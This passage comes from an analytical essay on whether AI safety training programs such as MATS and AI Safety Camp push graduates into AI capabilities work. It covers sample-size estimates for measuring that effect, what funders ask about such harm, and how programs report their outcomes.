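where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group with the outcome. This gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes that each cohort provides 63 people per group, which would use everyone on the 2026 waiting list.

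| Difference to detect | People needed in each group | Cohorts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 60% in safety | about 80 | 2 |
| 80% against 70% in safety | about 290 | 5 |
| 10% against 5% in capabilities | about 430 | 7 |

A study of two cohorts could therefore show whether MATS greatly increases the number of people in safety, but it could easily miss a doubling of the number in capabilities. At three cohorts a year, seven cohorts would take more than two years, plus 18 months of follow-up. A study of one cohort could reliably detect a difference in capabilities work only if it were as large as 10% versus 29%. A full regression discontinuity analysis would need even more people, because it also has to estimate how outcomes vary with applicants' scores.

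Programs could get some of the data right away from earlier cohorts, and several programs could pool their data. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants who agree to share their information, which could make this easier. But the programs would have to use the same definition of capabilities work, and a pooled result might not hold for any single program. They would also need fresh consent or a documented legal basis, because they collected applicants' scores to make admissions decisions, not to study careers.

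A lottery among borderline applicants would make the groups more comparable. Kidd opposes randomizing MATS admissions because mentors are unpaid volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and because he thinks picking even slightly weaker fellows could be a significant loss when powerful AI may be only a few years away. Following people already on a waiting list avoids both problems, since the admissions decisions have already been made. Kidd also pointed out that MATS's most important results typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, which would delay either kind of study.

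Another objection, from someone who has worked with ML4Good, is that a comparison at the cutoff measures the effect on the weakest people admitted, while the top three in a class of 15 may account for most of its impact. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without a program, so its effect on them may be smaller. This is more convincing for ordinary jobs than for companies that begin when two people meet on a course. A study of a few hundred applicants would probably miss the rare founder who could do more harm than the rest of a cohort, and it couldn't measure how often such founders appear.

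### What a program could change

Tracking can reduce spillover only if staff use the results. If people with a certain background often went into capabilities work, a program could screen such applicants more carefully. If fellows whose mentors worked at labs did so more often than other fellows, it could choose more mentors from nonprofits or give fellows more contact with other employers.

MATS has used information about its alumni to plan admissions, but not to avoid speeding up AI. Its *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* (2026) found that reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records consistently predicted what those applicants published after the program, and recommended continuing to ask about publications. It did not examine which applicants later worked on capabilities, and a strong publication record could help someone get a job in either safety or capabilities.

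Kidd said in the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit that MATS also uses fellows' outcomes and feedback when choosing mentors for later cohorts. He didn't say whether a fellow taking a capabilities job counted against their mentor. No program appears to have reported changing its admissions or mentors because too many alumni had gone into capabilities work. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment of its impact and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

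Individual mentors have too few fellows for a program to judge them by how many go into capabilities work. If 10% of all fellows do, a mentor with four fellows has a 34% chance of having at least one who does. Among 100 such mentors, about five would have two or more by chance alone, so a program that dropped those five would mostly be removing mentors who were unlucky.

Differences are easier to detect in larger groups. MATS had 631 alumni by August 2026. If half had worked with lab mentors and half with other mentors, staff with a complete count could probably detect a difference as large as 14% of one group working on capabilities against 7% of the other. Staff would still have to consider whether the mentors caused the difference, since fellows who already want to work at a lab are more likely to choose a mentor there.

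Results also arrive slowly. If MATS waits 18 months to see where a cohort ends up, it will have admitted four or five more cohorts. Learning why people took a job could be useful sooner. Each time an alumnus moves into capabilities work, a program could ask when they first considered it, who recruited them and whether the program had helped them get the job. At MATS that might mean about 60 conversations if the 10% estimate is right. Alumni would be more willing to talk if someone outside the program asked the questions and kept their names private, because people who expect criticism can stop replying.

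## What funders ask for and what programs show them

Most training programs depend on donations, so funders could require them to count the graduates who go into capabilities work. Funders' public documents suggest that few funders require this.

### Who pays for the programs

Coefficient Giving is probably the largest funder. Its capacity-building team has 11 staff, about a third of the organization's AI grantmaking capacity, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The team gave away at least $150 million in 2025, but that money also paid for events, student groups and career advice.

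The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits evaluators to advise wealthy donors, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. It expected its 2026 rounds to distribute $20 million to $40 million, some of it for causes such as climate change and animal welfare. Its list of 2026 grants includes GovAI and AI Safety Camp, a part-time online research program. The list also names a second donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who is the main backer of Coefficient Giving, another of the field's biggest funders.

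The Long-Term Future Fund supported smaller projects, including time for people to learn research skills. EA Funds, which ran it, reports that the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million from 2017 until it closed in 2026. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and started with about $1 million. Individual donors also give directly through Manifund, a website where projects post proposals.

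### What they ask about harm

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is the open call that covers training programs, and its first aim is to help new people into work on AI risk. It suggests that programs on information security and the governance of computing power may be neglected. It doesn't mention spillover or any other harm a program might do. Applicants describe themselves, their organization and their planned activities, and staff may ask follow-up questions, so the subject could still come up privately.

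The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form since replaced, asked for a plan for impact in one to three sentences, a budget and a list of salaries. It also asked how confident applicants were that they would spend the money as planned. The form didn't ask about harm, although applicants attached a longer document about their history and plans. The form did ask which other funders had turned them down and why, which might have revealed a worry about spillover.

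The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), where some of the Long-Term Future Fund's former managers planned to continue making grants, has the clearest policy. Its *Our grantmaking process* says the fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm. It worries most about work that could make AI progress significantly faster, but also about "safety-washing," or making dangerous AI look safe. One person assesses each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost.

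The ARM Fund also warns that a bad grant, unlike a bad venture investment, can do active harm. EA Funds takes a view closer to a venture investor's in its launch announcement for the Transformative AI Fund. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few great successes to justify the rest, and the announcement doesn't discuss grants that do harm.

None of these funders appears to have published a case of refusing a training program, or attaching conditions to its grant, because of spillover. Such cases may still exist, since funders reveal little about refusals. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund approved 37.4% of all applications, or half of those it didn't reject at first sight. The fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes grants that it narrowly accepted or rejected, but changes the details so that readers can't identify them. SFF's public list gives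 each grant's recipient, amount and purpose. The purpose listed for both GovAI and AI Safety Camp is "general support."

Applicants may not learn the reason either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives feedback only to those it recommends for funding, so a program it turned down over spillover wouldn't know what to change. It also "does not track grantee activity after a grant," though the body that pays out the money may ask for reports. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports with examples of what it funded and why. Applicants would learn more from those, but the examples still wouldn't include refusals.

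Funders sometimes admit that concerns other than effectiveness affect their choices. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's departing head described avoiding some promising grants because of the legal and reputational risks to the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. A funder could be just as open about avoiding grants that might speed up AI.

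Lightcone Commons, a newer platform started by Habryka, could make it easier for donors to act on this concern. Habryka thinks some field-building is predictably very harmful. The platform expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators rank projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. A donor who worries about spillover could give more weight to evaluators who share that worry, but programs would still have to supply the evidence.

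### Why a survey of successes misses spillover

Coefficient Giving ran similar career surveys in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its grants. In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents said at least one of their four most important influences was a program or organization that the capacity-building team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%.

Bergal pointed out that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do field-building themselves, and that respondents may have been more likely to think of Coefficient Giving's grantees because they knew who was asking. The team tries to correct for some of these weaknesses when it uses the results.

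This survey couldn't measure spillover even if its sample were perfectly representative, because it covered only people who were doing valuable work on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It can estimate how many of those people a program influenced, but a funder measuring spillover needs to know how many of the people a program influenced went on to work on capabilities.

Suppose two programs each train 100 people and send 60 into safety, but the first sends 5 into capabilities and the second sends 35. If the survey reaches half of the safety workers and everyone it reaches names their program, each program gets 30 mentions. The two look equally good in the survey, even though the second sent seven times as many people into capabilities. Some of the 329 respondents did work at AI companies, but someone who had left safety to train larger models would not normally have qualified for the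 survey.

The personal stories in Bergal's essay have the same limitation. Two of the nine people who told them now work at Coefficient Giving, and a third, Kidd, runs one of its largest grantees.

Coefficient Giving could learn more by putting its question to a different group, people on capabilities teams at frontier labs. If it asked 300 of them what had influenced their careers, and 5% named a program that it funds, it would have 15 people to investigate. Some of them would have gone to the labs anyway, but the survey would at least cover the teams where spillover occurs.

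An appendix to the essay lists three ways field-building can do harm: misrepresenting important ideas to the public, putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, and giving power to people who make the field worse. Spillover isn't on the list, though it could come under the third. Bergal had heard arguments that whole classes of field-building were harmful, but chose largely not to cover them and invited readers who found them decisive to talk in person. Bergal does accept in the essay that a reader can doubt some programs and support others.

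When a reader asked in the comments how much these programs lead people into capabilities work, the replies relied on MATS's own alumni figures and a made-up example. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving is well placed to give a better answer.

### What programs choose to report

Programs mostly report the results they are trying to achieve.

| Program | Main measures of success | Capabilities jobs |
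|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Strong participants, new skills, ties to the field, progress toward safety careers | Not among its criteria |
| MATS | Alumni working in safety, publications, organizations founded | Counted in a 2024 survey; a ratio given in a 2026 comment |
| AI Safety Camp | New safety researchers and the cost of each | Not counted |

ARENA could meet all four of its criteria and still have high spillover. A participant could arrive with strong skills, improve them, make friends in the field and apply for safety jobs, then join a pretraining team a year later. MATS is unusual in having published a figure for alumni who work on capabilities, but its advertisements leave it out and feature the 80% who work in safety.

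Unlike most programs, AI Safety Camp paid outsiders to assess it. Its organizers raised $10,000 for the work and hired Arb Research, a consultancy. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that Arb's two directors, Yagudin among them, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organizers could comment on the draft.

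Besides surveying participants, the researchers looked up the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps. They found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work on their camp projects. They judged that the camp had plausibly shifted 8 of the 21 toward safety. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher.

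The assessment could not show whether the camp sped up AI, because Holton and Yagudin openly assumed that it had no negative effects on its participants or the field. They also assumed that more safety research is good, while noting that this would be wrong if the research increased AI risk. The count of 21 included publications on AI in general, so a first paper on making models more capable could have helped someone qualify. The assessment also repeats the organizers' list of jobs participants had obtained, which includes positions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without separating safety jobs from capabilities jobs.

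How much this matters depends on the break-even ratio. Suppose a $60,000 camp adds 5 safety researchers, at $12,000 each, but also adds 5 capabilities researchers. At a break-even ratio of 10, the 5 capabilities researchers cancel out half of one safety researcher, and the cost of each remaining safety researcher rises to about $13,300. At a ratio of 2, the cost doubles to $24,000, and at a ratio of 1, the camp has no net benefit. The researchers who looked up people's careers could also have made a rough count of capabilities jobs for little extra money.

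### A test for reassurance

A measure protects against spillover only if its results would be different when spillover was high and someone would act on that difference. A measure that fails either condition can still reassure funders.

A funder may learn almost nothing about spillover from asking participants about their plans on the last day of a program. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 20% chance that the program has high spillover, and nearly all participants say they plan to work on safety. If that result is 80% likely when spillover is high and 90% likely when it is low, the funder should lower the 20% estimate only to about 18%.

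Suppose someone checks where graduates work two years later and finds few in capabilities jobs. If that result is 10% likely when spillover is high and 80% likely when it is low, the chance that spillover is high falls from 20% to about 3%.

Coefficient Giving's 60% and AI Safety Camp's cost per researcher both fail the first part of the test. MATS's 80% only partly passes. It means at most 20% of alumni could work on capabilities, but the actual number could be anywhere from zero to one for every four alumni in safety. The ratio of eight safety jobs to one in capabilities clearly passes, because it would drop if more alumni took capabilities jobs.

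The second part is harder to pass. No funder appears to have said publicly what ratio would lead it to cut a grant or require changes. This may be because no plausible ratio would. A funder that accepts a break-even ratio of 10 should keep supporting a program until the program adds ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. Even a perfect count would mostly reassure that funder and would be unlikely to change its funding decision.

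The count could still affect how a program works. A funder and a program could agree in advance that if more than, say, 10% of a cohort were in capabilities work after two years, the program would interview those graduates and review its choice of mentors. Agreeing in advance makes bad results harder to explain away. The funder could also ask for prompt notice whenever a graduate starts an AI company, because one very harmful founder would barely change the percentage.

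### Why funders might reasonably ask for less

Good evaluators are scarce. The Long-Term Future Fund's head argued that grantmakers rarely understand an area deeply without many years of experience in it, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to get that experience. The fund therefore relied on people who spent most of their time running organizations or doing research. Judging spillover into capabilities from research results is especially hard. Holton and Yagudin declined to assess the quality of the camp's research, partly because it is often unclear how much a piece of work contributes to safety versus capabilities.

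Funders get little outside scrutiny. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes an attempt to evaluate grantmakers who work on catastrophic risks, so that donors would know whom to trust. Of the eight grantmakers approached for 2026, only one was available and ready, and it specialized in nuclear weapons. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. The evaluators will judge whether the fund is among the most cost-effective places to give, and would take account of spillover only if they chose to look for it.

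Small programs can fairly object to the cost of assessments. EA Funds notes that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens, and an assessment like AI Safety Camp's would use 40% of it. But large funders could pay for assessments themselves. Fifty assessments a year at $10,000 each would cost $500,000, about 0.3% of what Coefficient Giving's team spent in 2025. Counting jobs also takes much less expertise than judging research, although somebody still has to decide which jobs are capabilities work.

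Funders also know things they can't publish. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* favors funding people already seen doing good work over people with good applications, usually after talking to them. A funder who knows a program's director well may hear about a graduate's move to a pretraining team long before any survey records it. Funders may have good reason to keep a refusal private, since publishing a suspicion that a program speeds up AI could unfairly damage the program.

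But private knowledge comes from a small group of people who know each other. One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement expected many recipients of its remaining money to be friends or former colleagues of the people giving it out. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it. Grantmakers who rely on private knowledge mostly hear from graduates who stayed in the field, the same group that Coefficient Giving's survey mostly reached. They could correct for this by asking each program which graduates it has lost touch with and paying someone to find out where those graduates work.
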